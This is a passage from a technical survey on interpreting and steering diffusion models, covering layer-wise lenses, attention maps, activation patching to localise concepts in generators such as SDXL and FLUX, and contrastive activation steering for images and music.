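Layers' contributions still add up in a diffusion transformer. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies the image generator FLUX.1, which has 19 blocks with separate weights for text and image tokens, followed by 38 blocks that process both together. In the first 19 blocks, each attention or feed-forward layer multiplies its output by a set of numbers called a gate and adds the result to the residual stream. The gates change between denoising steps but stay constant within each step, so within a step the residual stream is the sum of everything earlier layers added to it.

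The readable output is missing, because no row of the last layer's matrix corresponds to "bicycle" or "red".

It is less clear whether FLUX.1's layers share a format. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, point out that the model's normalisation depends on the denoising step and the prompt, which could prevent methods that work on ordinary transformers from working here. They also found that a few dozen directions account for most of the variation in the residual stream, which would be unusual in a text model. They suggest that these directions may encode CLIP image embeddings, the noise or the position of each patch. If the directions encode noise or position, a lens on FLUX.1 might mostly show that information rather than the image's content.

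### Letting the image model draw the text encoder's layers

An image generator contains one component that closely resembles a language model, namely its text encoder. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, took the encoder's activations from an intermediate layer and had the rest of the generator turn them into a picture. If h^l stands for the vectors of all prompt tokens after layer l, ln_f for the encoder's final normalisation and Diff for the complete denoising process, the picture is

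I = Diff(ln_f(h^l))

The final normalisation is essential for coherent images. The group avoided a trained map like the tuned lens's because it might add information that the layer does not contain.

They applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP encoder, and Deep Floyd, which uses T5. For each prompt, they generated images from every fourth layer with four different starting noises. Human annotators and GPT-4V then answered roughly 66,560 questions about the images, such as whether a particular object appeared in the right colour.

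In Deep Floyd, single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, but "A pink snail and an orange donut" was correct only at layer 24. Images from earlier layers often contained the right things in the wrong relation, and Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts". For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting.

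The two encoders also handled prompts with two nouns differently. In Deep Floyd's T5, the noun that governed the other grammatically tended to appear at an earlier layer, regardless of word order, while in Stable Diffusion's CLIP, the first noun in the prompt usually appeared first, regardless of grammar. For rare animals, images from successive T5 layers showed some animal, then some mammal, then the right species, while CLIP's first meaningful image already looked much like the final one.

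Toker and colleagues drew these main results from prompts for which every image from the last layer was correct, so the last layer scores perfectly by construction and some rise towards the end was bound to appear. The denoiser was also trained on the encoder's last layer, so a bad image from layer 4 may mean either that the concept is absent or that the denoiser can't use that layer's format. A good image is stronger evidence that the concept is present, though the denoiser may have filled in details from its own training.

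When a final image did not match a simple prompt, such as one coloured object, an earlier layer had given a correct image in about 80% of cases. Two prompts with two objects each led to much the same error in the final image, but the images from earlier layers differed. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", earlier layers produced each object correctly on its own, but the last layer failed to combine them. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase.

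In *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) used this observation to make images match their prompts more closely. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, tends to ignore the colour in "Earth is a purple planet". During the early denoising steps, the group added the text encoders' first-block activations, multiplied by a small factor, to the final activations. This raised image-prompt agreement scores by up to 19.1 percentage points across four sets of prompts.

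The justification for the method is a theorem that later layers can't contain more information about the prompt than earlier ones, since each layer computes its output from the previous one. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that a denoiser can use the extra information in earlier layers. The improved images are better evidence that it can use at least some of it.

All these experiments examine the text encoder. The denoiser runs from start to finish every time, and its own layers remain closed.

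### From text encoders to image encoders

In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to an image encoder, the 48-block CLIP network that gives the image generator Kandinsky 2.2 its description of a picture. They encoded photographs and used Kandinsky's decoder to turn the activations after each block into images. These images began to resemble the photographs around block 30, far later than in text encoders.

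They also wanted to see what individual attention heads contribute (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer). Here the Diffusion Lens failed, since most heads gave similar pictures that had little to do with the photograph. The group therefore developed the Diffusion Steering Lens. They ran the encoder once on the photograph and once on random noise. If x is a head's output for the photograph and x* its output for the noise, they replaced it with

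x_new = x* + α (x − x*)

where α was 100. In every later layer, they substituted the outputs from the noise run, so that no later head or feed-forward layer could respond to the change. Kandinsky's decoder then drew the result, which showed only what the head adds directly to the encoder's output.

Two tests supported the method. In the first, switching off heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to change the encoder's output more than switching off other heads, although some heads whose pictures resembled it closely had little effect. In the second, the group pasted an object such as a flower onto photographs and used a vision-language model to find the heads whose pictures showed the object. Switching these heads off one by one moved the output back towards that of the original photograph. This worked much better than switching off random heads, and nearly as well as a search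 that measured each head's effect directly. The study used only eight photographs, and Takatsuki and colleagues warn that the steering may alter an activation's content and that the decoder may add artefacts.

The Diffusion Steering Lens can't yet serve as a lens for generators. It needs an existing decoder that turns the encoder's final output into a picture, and Takatsuki and colleagues leave models without one to future work. A denoiser's output at a single step is a velocity or noise prediction, not a description of a picture. That output also affects the finished image through all the remaining steps, which the method doesn't cover.

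### The estimated image at each step

Researchers can, however, compute the image that a denoiser's output implies, using the formula for the clean latent:

estimated x_0 = (x_t − s_t e) / a_t

Suppose one number in the noisy latent is 1.0, the network predicts that its noise is 0.5, and at this step a_t = 0.6 and s_t = 0.8. The estimate of the clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0. Doing this for every number and passing the result through the VAE's decoder shows the network's current prediction as an image.

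The estimate depends less on the network's output as generation proceeds. In this example, raising the predicted noise by 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.13. Near the end, with a_t = 0.98 and s_t = 0.2, the same change lowers it by only 0.02, because nearly all of the picture is already in the latent. A good picture at a late step is therefore weak evidence about what the network computed at that step.

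Won and colleagues used the estimate to judge when the layout had formed. At each step, they measured the squared difference between the current estimate and the previous one. While this difference kept growing, they assumed the layout was still forming and continued to add the early text activations. Once it stopped growing, they went back to the ordinary ones. This rule needs only the size of the change, so it works even when the early estimates are too blurred for a person to interpret.

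The series of pictures shows progress over denoising steps, not over layers as the logit lens does. Each picture comes from the last layer, after all the others have run, so it can't show which layer introduced the bicycle.

### Attention maps

Attention maps come from inside the network. At each image position, a cross-attention layer computes a weight for each prompt token, and these weights add up to one. It then sums the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Plotting the weight of "bicycle" at every position gives a heat map of where the network attends to that word.

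DAAM (Diffusion Attentive Attribution Maps), designed for U-Nets, combines attention maps across layers and heads into one map per word. ConceptAttention makes similar maps for multimodal DiTs by comparing the attention layers' output vectors for image patches with those for chosen concept words.

Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, used DAAM to follow words through the 30 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ran 60 prompts with 16 starting noises each. To measure how concentrated a map was, they scaled it so that its values p_i added up to one and computed its entropy:

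H = −Σ p_i log p_i

On a 64 by 64 grid, attention spread evenly over all positions has an entropy of 8.3, and attention spread evenly over a sixteenth of them has an entropy of 5.5. The researchers also found that the maps shifted most in the early steps and settled later. For the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" stayed on the fruit, while the map for "table" spread across the surface beneath it. Maps for an attribute such as "red" often overlapped with those for the object.

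These patterns are plausible, but a heat map is not evidence that a word caused what appears in the image. Suppose an image position gives "the" a weight of 0.6 and "bicycle" a weight of 0.1. If the value vector for "the" has length 0.1 and the one for "bicycle" has length 5, then "bicycle" contributes about eight times as much to the result, even though "the" looks six times stronger in the heat map. The text encoder also mixes information from other words into each word's vector, so attention to "apple" may bring in "red" as well. Even a large contribution may have no effect on the finished image if later layers don't use it.

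Attention has some causal influence. Xiao and Legrady cite Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that modifies cross-attention maps to keep a picture's layout while the prompt changes. This is evidence that the maps as a whole help determine the layout, but it doesn't validate the heat map of a particular word. Xiao and Legrady warn that people may read too much into the maps, which they call an attribution signal and not a complete account of the mechanism.

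Attention maps are harder to interpret in a multimodal DiT. FLUX.1 at 512 by 512 pixels has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions in the same attention layer, so each position divides its attention among all 1,536. The text vectors also take in information from the image at every block. By the tenth block, the vector at "apple" may describe the particular apple in the picture as well as the word.

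### Codes in place of words

Autoregressive image generators meet most of the requirements of the logit lens, since their last layer scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary, but the entries are codes rather than words. In the usual arrangement, described in *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026), an encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest one from a learned list, the codebook. The generator learns to predict the codebook index for each position in the grid, usually row by row, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

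A researcher can therefore apply the last matrix to layer 10 and find that code 417 ranks first. Looking up that code's vector doesn't help much, because the code's appearance depends partly on its neighbours. *LANTERN++* (2025) explains that the decoder works on the whole grid in generators such as LlamaGen and Lumina-mGPT. Several codes may also stand for nearly the same texture, so a change in the top-ranked code between layers may make no visible difference.

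One solution would be to run the generator over a finished image, take the top-ranked code from layer 10 at every position, and decode the whole grid. Repeating this for each layer would produce a series of pictures, the nearest equivalent to the heat maps of words that researchers make for language models. The pictures would make the early layers look somewhat better than they are, because the generator would have the correct earlier codes as input at each position. In a music generator such as MusicGen, the same procedure would produce a short audio clip for each layer. A 2025 survey by Lin and colleagues mentioned applying the logit lens to models that both interpret and generate images, but only as something researchers could try.

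Protein models avoid this problem because their vocabulary consists of amino acids. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the logit lens and the tuned lens to these models.

### DiffusionGemma: words without a working lens

If the logit lens fails on an image diffusion model, the cause could be the lack of output words or the repeated denoising. DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's text model, helps separate the two because it outputs words but still denoises. It starts with a block of random word pieces and revises them all together, usually over 12 to 16 steps. The researchers had trouble using the logit lens on its middle layers, which suggests that having a vocabulary of words is not enough for the lens to work, though they report this in one remark without an experiment.

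Other results in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* are evidence against the obvious explanation, repeated denoising. Between steps, the model passes on its current word pieces and, for each position, an average of word vectors weighted by the words' predicted probabilities. The researchers used the logit lens to reduce each average to a few words. Keeping only the eight most probable words, or only those with a probability above 3%, was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of mathematics, science and coding. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the words kept, even in the first steps, matched or resembled a word within ten positions in the final text.

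This test is easier than reading a middle layer because the model builds these vectors from word probabilities. Still, the information passed from step to step is mostly readable as words, so repeated denoising doesn't by itself make a model's internal state unreadable.

Evidence from other text models that generate by denoising also weakens the suspicion. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used a version of the logit lens on four of them, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, to help decide which layers to study further. The lens evidently provided some useful information, though its readings at each layer may not have been accurate.

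More likely, DiffusionGemma's middle layers use a different format from its last layer, as in many ordinary language models. If so, a tuned lens should do better. Another check would be to apply the plain logit lens to Gemma 4, the ordinary language model whose architecture DiffusionGemma uses. If the lens does just as badly there, denoising is probably not the cause.

### The missing lens for image DiTs

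As of late 2026, there appears to be no established layer-by-layer lens for the denoiser of an image DiT. In their main text, Mazur and colleagues review earlier work on attention maps, sparse autoencoders, scores for individual components and direct weight edits, but no method that decodes the denoiser's successive layers into pictures.

To build such a lens, a researcher would take the image tokens after one block, such as block 10, at a fixed denoising step, apply the network's final normalisation and output layer, and convert the resulting velocity into an estimated image. Repeating this for each block would give a row of pictures from the first block to the last. Since each token's vector is a sum of the earlier layers' outputs, the researcher could also leave out one layer's output and compare the pictures.

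The middle blocks probably need a trained map, as in the tuned lens, and one map per block may not be enough because the normalisation changes with the denoising step. The estimate also includes the noisy latent, so at a late step even a block that contributed nothing useful would yield a recognisable picture. The researcher would therefore have to compare each picture with one made from the latent alone.

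The closest working substitute is the language model that Yamamoto and colleagues trained to answer questions from a denoiser's activations. Unlike the logit lens, it needs training, and it may give a plausible answer that the activations don't contain.

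## Can patching find the parts of a generator that produce a concept?

Patching can test whether a generator uses the information that a probe or lens finds in it. In image generators, most patching experiments swap the text that reaches the attention layers, because two prompts can differ in a single concept while the rest of the run stays the same.

### One patching run

In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used 200 pairs of prompts, such as "A sign that says STOP" and "A sign that says LOVE", to find the layers that determine which word a generator writes in a picture.

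A cross-attention layer computes two vectors from each prompt token: the value vector described earlier, and a key, which it compares with the image vector at each position to set the token's weight. The layer receives nothing else from the prompt, so replacing the keys and values replaces the prompt for that layer alone. A run goes as follows:

1. Generate an image from the STOP prompt and keep the starting noise.
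2. Generate an image from the LOVE prompt with the same noise, and store the text keys and values of every layer at every denoising step.
3. Generate the STOP image again, but at one layer use the stored LOVE keys and values at every step.
4. Have a text-recognition program read the new image, and score how well the letters match "LOVE".

The researcher repeats the last two steps for each layer.

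The score needs two reference points. The unpatched STOP image won't score zero, because the two words share an O, and the LOVE image may not get full marks, because generators misspell. The normalised effect places the patched score between the two:

effect = (patched − baseline) / (full concept − baseline)

The baseline is the STOP image's score, and the full-concept score is the LOVE image's. If these are 0.20 and 0.40 and the patched image scores 0.32, the effect is (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.6, which means the swap at one layer made 60% of the difference that the whole prompt makes.

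Staniszewski and colleagues published such scores for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which has 70 cross-attention layers. The normalised effects below are calculated from those scores. The last column gives each image's similarity to the unpatched one, with 1 meaning identical.

| Layers given the target prompt | Match with target word | Normalised effect | Similarity to unpatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
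| None | 0.19 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 55–57 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10 layers | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 30 layers | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| All 70 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Three layers in SDXL produce nearly all of the change in the writing. Giving the target prompt to the other 67 as well changes the word little further but alters the rest of the picture. The three-layer effect is a ratio, and SDXL spells so poorly that its denominator is only 0.15. Rounding in the published scores alone therefore leaves the effect anywhere between 0.80 and 0.93.

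### Sufficient, necessary and redundant layers

A layer is sufficient for a concept if supplying the concept only at that layer makes it appear in the output. The layer is necessary if removing the concept only at that layer makes it disappear.

A layer can be sufficient to produce a concept without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose layers 5 and 9 can each produce a bicycle from the word "bicycle". If a researcher replaces the word with "object" at only one of these layers, the bicycle stays, because the other layer still receives "bicycle". A search that removes the word from one layer at a time would therefore miss both layers, while a search that adds it to one layer at a time would find them. If the bicycle instead appears only when both layers receive the word, adding the word at one of them does nothing, but removing it from either makes the bicycle disappear.

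Replacing STOP with LOVE at one layer combines the two tests, since it removes one word and supplies another. If the sign still shows STOP, the patched layer may play no part in producing the text, or the other layers, which still receive STOP, may override it.

Patching several layers together can find redundant ones, but SDXL's 70 layers form 2,415 pairs and 54,740 triples, and each test requires many images. Researchers therefore test only neighbouring layers, or first rank the layers using a measure that takes less compute.

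The method of removing the concept also matters. Adding noise to a whole block, as in the video experiments above, can disrupt everything the block does, whereas using a neutral prompt removes little besides the concept.

### Two answers from the same network

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to test whether a single layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is sufficient to restore a concept. They added noise to the vector for "dog" in a caption such as "A photo of a dog in a park", so that the dog disappeared, then restored one layer's activations at every denoising step. If the dog came back, they counted the layer as causal. They decided whether it had come back using the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a caption, and set the threshold using human judgements on ten prompts for each type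 of attribute.

Many layers in the U-Net passed this test, especially in the expanding half, and which ones passed depended on the attribute. For example, the first self-attention layer restored an artist's style but not objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers mattered less than self-attention layers and ResNet blocks, the U-Net's convolutional units.

In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token passed the test. This may be partly because a repair at the first layer gives every later layer a cleaner input.

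Another experiment helps explain the spread through the U-Net. The group replaced the entire encoded caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Copying the output of one early ResNet block still brought the object back, so that block's activations contained enough information to produce the object without further input from the text.

The block may not have created the dog, because a ResNet block normally adds its result to its input, so its output includes what earlier layers contributed. Copying that output copies those contributions too. Many layers can therefore pass such a test simply because the dog is already present in the activations they receive.

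*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei et al., 2024) repeated the tracing on newer generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 again had a single causal location in its text encoder, but SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5, did not. No layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect either.

They then changed the test to find which layers were necessary for producing a concept. Most cross-attention layers received "A house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones received "a painting". They moved this window through the network and chose the position that most reduced the CLIP score for the original prompt. They tested objects the same way, for example by replacing "Snoopy" with "dog".

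For facts, they tested sufficiency instead. They gave "Joe Biden" to the window and "the President of the United States" to all other layers, then looked for the window position whose output best matched the new name. The chosen windows are two to five layers long, and the table shows where each begins.

| Generator | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
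| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Five people then compared 132 pairs of images from before and after the swap and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The headline success rate of 92.58% counts every rating of 2 or more as a success. If only ratings of 4 or more count, the rate is 87% for facts, 62% for objects and 37.5% for style, so traces of a style often remained after the swap.

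In Stable Diffusion 2.1, tracing found causal layers throughout the U-Net, while the prompt swap found only three consecutive layers. Both tests used the same network, so the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Tracing finds layers whose activations contain enough of the concept to restore it, whereas the prompt swap finds the layers where the prompt introduces it. A style such as Van Gogh's can therefore enter the image through three layers and be present in dozens of later ones.

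### When the text changes from layer to layer

In an ordinary U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same encoded prompt, so a researcher can compute the replacement keys and values from that encoding without storing anything from a second run.

Feeding the text encoder's output directly into one block doesn't work with the joint attention of a multimodal DiT such as Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, because later blocks never received that kind of input in training. The text that enters block 10, for example, already depends on the nine blocks before it and on the picture so far. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore stored each layer's text keys and values during a complete run with the target prompt. When patching, they replaced the text keys and values with the stored ones and left those of the image tokens unchanged.

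One of 24 layers in Stable Diffusion 3 responded strongly, as did one of 22 in DeepFloyd. The group describes such layers as responsible for the written text. They measured how well the images matched both the old word and the new one, so their scores allow a more detailed interpretation. The table shows the scores before and after the swap.

| Generator | Patched layers | Old word | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
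| SDXL | 3 | 0.354 → 0.194 | 0.206 → 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd | 1 | 0.554 → 0.260 | 0.244 → 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 | 0.544 → 0.266 | 0.231 → 0.333 |

In all three generators, patching lowers the old word's score almost to that of an unrelated word, so the patched layers are nearly necessary. Their sufficiency varies by generator. Assuming each generator would normally write the new word as well as it wrote the old one, the normalised effect for the new word is 0.80 in SDXL, 0.75 in DeepFloyd and only 0.33 in Stable Diffusion 3. The Stable Diffusion 3 layer did better on simple sign prompts, where the new word scored 0.68, so its sufficiency seems to depend on the prompt.

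Joint attention also makes it harder to tell what a swap transfers. The stored text tokens contain information about the target picture, so swapping them in might also transfer its background. Staniszewski and colleagues checked this with target prompts that described both a different word and a different background. The images from Stable Diffusion 3 matched the original background more closely than the new one (CLIP scores of 0.684 and 0.446), so the swap mainly transferred the word.

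A second difficulty is that the text tokens also attend to the swapped keys and values, so every later block receives altered text tokens. A strong effect from a swap at one layer may therefore come partly from later layers.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for concepts in three diffusion transformers without patching every block in turn. They ranked the blocks by attention contribution, which measures how much a prompt token adds to an image token:

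contribution = ‖ Σ_h a_h v_h W_h ‖

For each attention head h, a_h is the attention weight, v_h is the text token's value vector, and W_h is the matrix that turns the head's result into its output. The double bars denote the length of the summed vector. This measure takes the length of the value vectors into account, which a heat map of attention weights does not. The group averaged it over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and picked the blocks with the highest totals.

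They then tested whether the selected blocks were necessary by giving them a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". For FLUX this took two runs, with the text entering the selected blocks copied from the neutral run. Anyone who repeats this has to decide whether to restore the original text after a patched block, because otherwise the next block will also receive altered text.

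In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, patching the top four removed the style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically required patching six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve. Patching the top blocks together and progressively adding more prevented redundant blocks from masking each other's effects.

They also compared the ranking with a search over all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks. The best window lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070 with about 1/28 of the computation. The search covered only 28 of the 376,740 possible sets of six, so another set might lower the score more.

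In FLUX, patching a given number of blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more readily than animals. Zarei and colleagues infer that information about animals is spread over more blocks. But part of the difference may arise because some subjects can change more than others before a viewer or a scoring model no longer recognises them. A small change to Albert Einstein's face is enough to make him unrecognisable, while a panther remains recognisable after larger changes.

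### Choices the prompt leaves open

Prompt swaps can't trace details that the prompt leaves out, such as whether "a photo of a person" shows a man or a woman.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, used probes for such cases. They generated many images from a general prompt, labeled them with a classifier, and trained a linear probe for each layer and denoising step on activations averaged over positions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes distinguished men from women more accurately using the outputs of self-attention layers than those of cross-attention layers, and accuracy was highest near the middle of the U-Net.

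Self-attention layers combine information from the whole image, so they could only be collecting signs of an outcome that the starting noise had already determined.

The group therefore also pushed the activations of two to four self-attention layers towards the less common outcomes. Fairness discrepancy, the distance between the mix of people in the images and the intended mix, fell from 0.564 to 0.087 for gender. These layers can evidently change the outcome, but the experiment doesn't show whether they normally determine it.

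### Do the results conflict?

Most of the disagreements are smaller than they seem, because the studies measured different things. For example, prompt-swap studies find cross-attention decisive, while Zaleska and colleagues find self-attention more informative. These findings can both be true of the same network, because the first concerns concepts that the prompt names and the second concerns details it omits.

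In DeepFloyd, Basu and colleagues (2024) found that the decisive window depended on the prompt. It began at layer 6 for the British monarch, layer 12 for the US president and for Van Gogh's style, and layer 16 for Monet's style. Staniszewski and colleagues, however, found that layer 17 controlled the written word across their prompts. Both results can hold because copying a word from the prompt is the same skill whatever the word, while the appearances of the monarch and the president are separate pieces of knowledge that need not be in the same place. Different concepts can still share layers, as style and facts do in SDXL and several musical concepts do in music generators.

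A window of two layers out of 16 controls Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while PixArt-α needs about twelve blocks out of 28. The networks and text encoders differ, but so do the criteria for how many layers are enough. Basu and colleagues stopped at two layers because adding more barely changed the CLIP score, although their raters often still saw the style. Zarei and colleagues kept adding blocks until a measure designed for artistic style fell below a threshold. This stricter criterion alone would raise the count, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the models without applying the same criterion to both.

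### Does locating a concept improve edits?

If a test has found the right place, an edit there should work better than the same edit elsewhere. Basu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in the text encoder. They changed one weight matrix in the first self-attention layer so that "Van Gogh" produced the output for a plain painting, and the style disappeared. The same change in the other eleven self-attention layers had almost no effect.

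The edit blocked one route to the concept, but the U-Net could still produce it. The prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced images in Van Gogh's style. After the group replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about Parisian scenery continued to produce the tower.

Knowing which layers control a concept is not always enough to edit it. In 2024, Basu and colleagues could change DeepFloyd's images by swapping the prompt in a few layers, but editing the weights of those layers produced incoherent images. The swap replaced the vectors of all the prompt's tokens, while the edit dealt only with the subject's last token. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder lets each token take in information from both earlier and later tokens, so the concept is spread over tokens that the edit did not reach. The paper reports that in the other generators, editing the located layers works better than editing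 all of them, but it supports this with only a few example images.

Staniszewski and colleagues provide stronger evidence from trying to improve SDXL's spelling with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Training all 70 cross-attention layers improved spelling quickly at first, but sharply reduced the variety of the images after about 20 passes through the data. Training only layers 55–57 kept improving spelling with little loss of variety.

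In this experiment, the choice of layers mattered, not just the number trained. Training other sets of three neighbouring layers gave much worse results than training the three located layers, and some sets made the spelling worse than it was before training. Training the three located layers on 20,000 images also gave better text than training all 70 layers on 200,000.

The benefit was less consistent when they used the swap itself to edit an image. On SDXL, swapping keys and values in the three located layers wrote the new word more accurately than Prompt-to-Prompt and took 10 seconds instead of 31. But on Stable Diffusion 3, a modified Prompt-to-Prompt scored 0.90 for the new word on simple prompts, against 0.68 for the one-layer swap, though it changed the rest of the picture more. Leaving the first few denoising steps unpatched is meant to preserve the picture better, but on those prompts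 it also lowered the one-layer swap's score to 0.53.

Preserving the rest of the image can matter even to someone who never saw the original. The group asked Stable Diffusion 3 for a man showing a strong emotion and holding a sign with an insult. Replacing the insult with milder words in the whole prompt also made the man's expression more neutral, but replacing it only at the located layer did not.

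Zarei and colleagues also found that training only the located parts helped. They taught PixArt-α to draw a particular dog from a few photographs by adjusting nine of its 28 blocks. Compared with training all the blocks, this made the images follow new prompts better and changed the appearance of other dog breeds less. To remove artists' styles, they trained five blocks, which worked about as well as training all 28 and used roughly 30% less memory. Comparing with all 28 blocks doesn't show whether the benefit came from choosing the right blocks or from changing fewer weights. For SDXL, the comparison with other sets of layers separated these two effects.

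Zaleska and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning than with steering. Training only the located layers lowered the gender discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.535, while an earlier fine-tuning method lowered it to 0.050 but reduced image quality more. The earlier method trained directly for a balanced mix of people, whereas Zaleska and colleagues used the standard denoising loss, so the choice of layers may not explain their smaller improvement.

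## Can a direction added to the activations control the output?

Patching copies an activation from another run, so it can only reproduce what that run contained. Steering adds a direction computed in advance from many runs, and the researcher can add it at any strength. This suits generators well. For example, a composer may want the same track slightly faster, but changing the prompt often produces a different track.

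### The contrastive vector

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "a jazz piece, with piano" and "a jazz piece". Suppose the two activations for pair i are

with piano: b_i + u + e_i

without piano: b_i + f_i

Here b_i is what the two runs share, u is what the piano adds, and e_i and f_i are accidental differences. Subtraction cancels b_i, and averaging over many pairs makes the accidental differences small:

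v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it) ≈ u

During generation, the researcher replaces an activation h with

h' = h + αv

In a simplified example, an activation consists of only two numbers. Two runs with piano give (6, 4) and (4, 8), with a mean of (5, 6). Two runs without it give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (3, 4). If a new run has h = (3, −1), then α = 0.5 changes it to (4.5, 1), and α = −0.5 changes it to (1.5, −3).

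Many researchers first rescale v to length 1. In the example, v has length 5, so the rescaled vector is s = (0.6, 0.8), and the same change needs α = 2.5. Strengths from two studies are therefore comparable only if both scaled the vector in the same way. Rescaling also removes a useful reference point, because with the original vector, α = 1 adds the average change that the concept made.

The dot product of s and h measures how far h already extends in the piano direction. Here it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1, and steering with α = 2.5 raises it to 3.5. The rest of h, which is (2.4, −1.8), stays the same.

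This assumes that a piano adds the same u to every piece. If it adds something different to a ballad than to a techno track, v is a compromise between the two. The vector also includes whatever usually comes with the concept, so steering with a jazz vector may also add saxophones and softer drums.

### Choices that a generator adds

To steer a language model, a researcher mainly has to choose a layer and which tokens to steer. Steering a diffusion model involves many more choices, as two studies show. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) removed concepts from images, and *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) added and removed musical properties. Both took their steering vectors from the outputs of cross-attention layers.

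Both groups averaged the activations over all image patches or moments of sound to get a single vector for the whole output. This works well for a style or tempo, which affects every part of the output, but poorly for a small moving object. That is why an averaged vector could not reverse the rolling ball in the video experiments described earlier.

Activations also change as the noise disappears, so Staniszewski and colleagues computed a separate vector for each of the 30 denoising steps in Ace-Step, a flow-matching music generator. Gaintseva and colleagues did the same for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For two larger models, SDXL and Sana, they instead took a vector from each model's distilled version, which can produce an image in a single step. That vector worked at every step of the full model.

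Classifier-free guidance runs the model both with and without the prompt, so either run or both can be steered. Staniszewski and colleagues steered only the run with the prompt. Steering both doubled the computation without significantly improving the result.

The choice of prompt pairs also matters. To remove Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues used 50 pairs such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a junco is a small bird). For nudity, they combined 15 descriptions of people with 14 situations to make 210 pairs. Both images in a pair started from the same noise, which reduces accidental differences between them.

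### Removing only what is there

A fixed strength is awkward for removing an object. Patches that show Snoopy need a large correction, while patches of sky need none. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore set the strength separately for each patch, using the dot product:

h' = h − β (s · h) s

In the two-number example, s · h is 1. With β = 1, the result is (2.4, −1.8), which has no component along s. The group used β = 2, which gives (1.8, −2.6). This reflects h, keeping its length but changing its dot product with s from 1 to −1. Each patch ends up as far on the opposite side as it was on the concept's side.

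Reflection also flips patches that were already on the opposite side, so a dot product of −1 becomes 1. To prevent this, the group used clipping, which leaves those patches unchanged. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 646 nude body parts in the output of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Steering reduced this to 12 without clipping and 7 with it, while the best earlier method in the comparison left 18.

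The dot products also show where in the image the concept will appear. At SDXL's first denoising step, they were high at the positions that later became Snoopy, and low everywhere when the prompt asked for Pikachu or a dog. A contrastive vector can therefore serve as a simple probe that needs no labelled patches.

Removing a concept still changed images of other subjects. Gaintseva and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods and then generated other subjects. The table gives the CLIP score for Snoopy and the Fréchet Inception Distance between the other subjects' images before and after erasure. Both should be low. SPM, DoCo and Receler erase a concept by training.

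| Method | Snoopy score | Change in Mickey Mouse | Change in dogs | Change in legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | – | – | – |
| SPM | 60.9 | 22.1 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 31.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Receler (weaker setting) | 49.1 | 105.9 | 50.2 | 40.1 |
| Steering with clipping | 48.5 | 89.6 | 31.8 | 37.1 |

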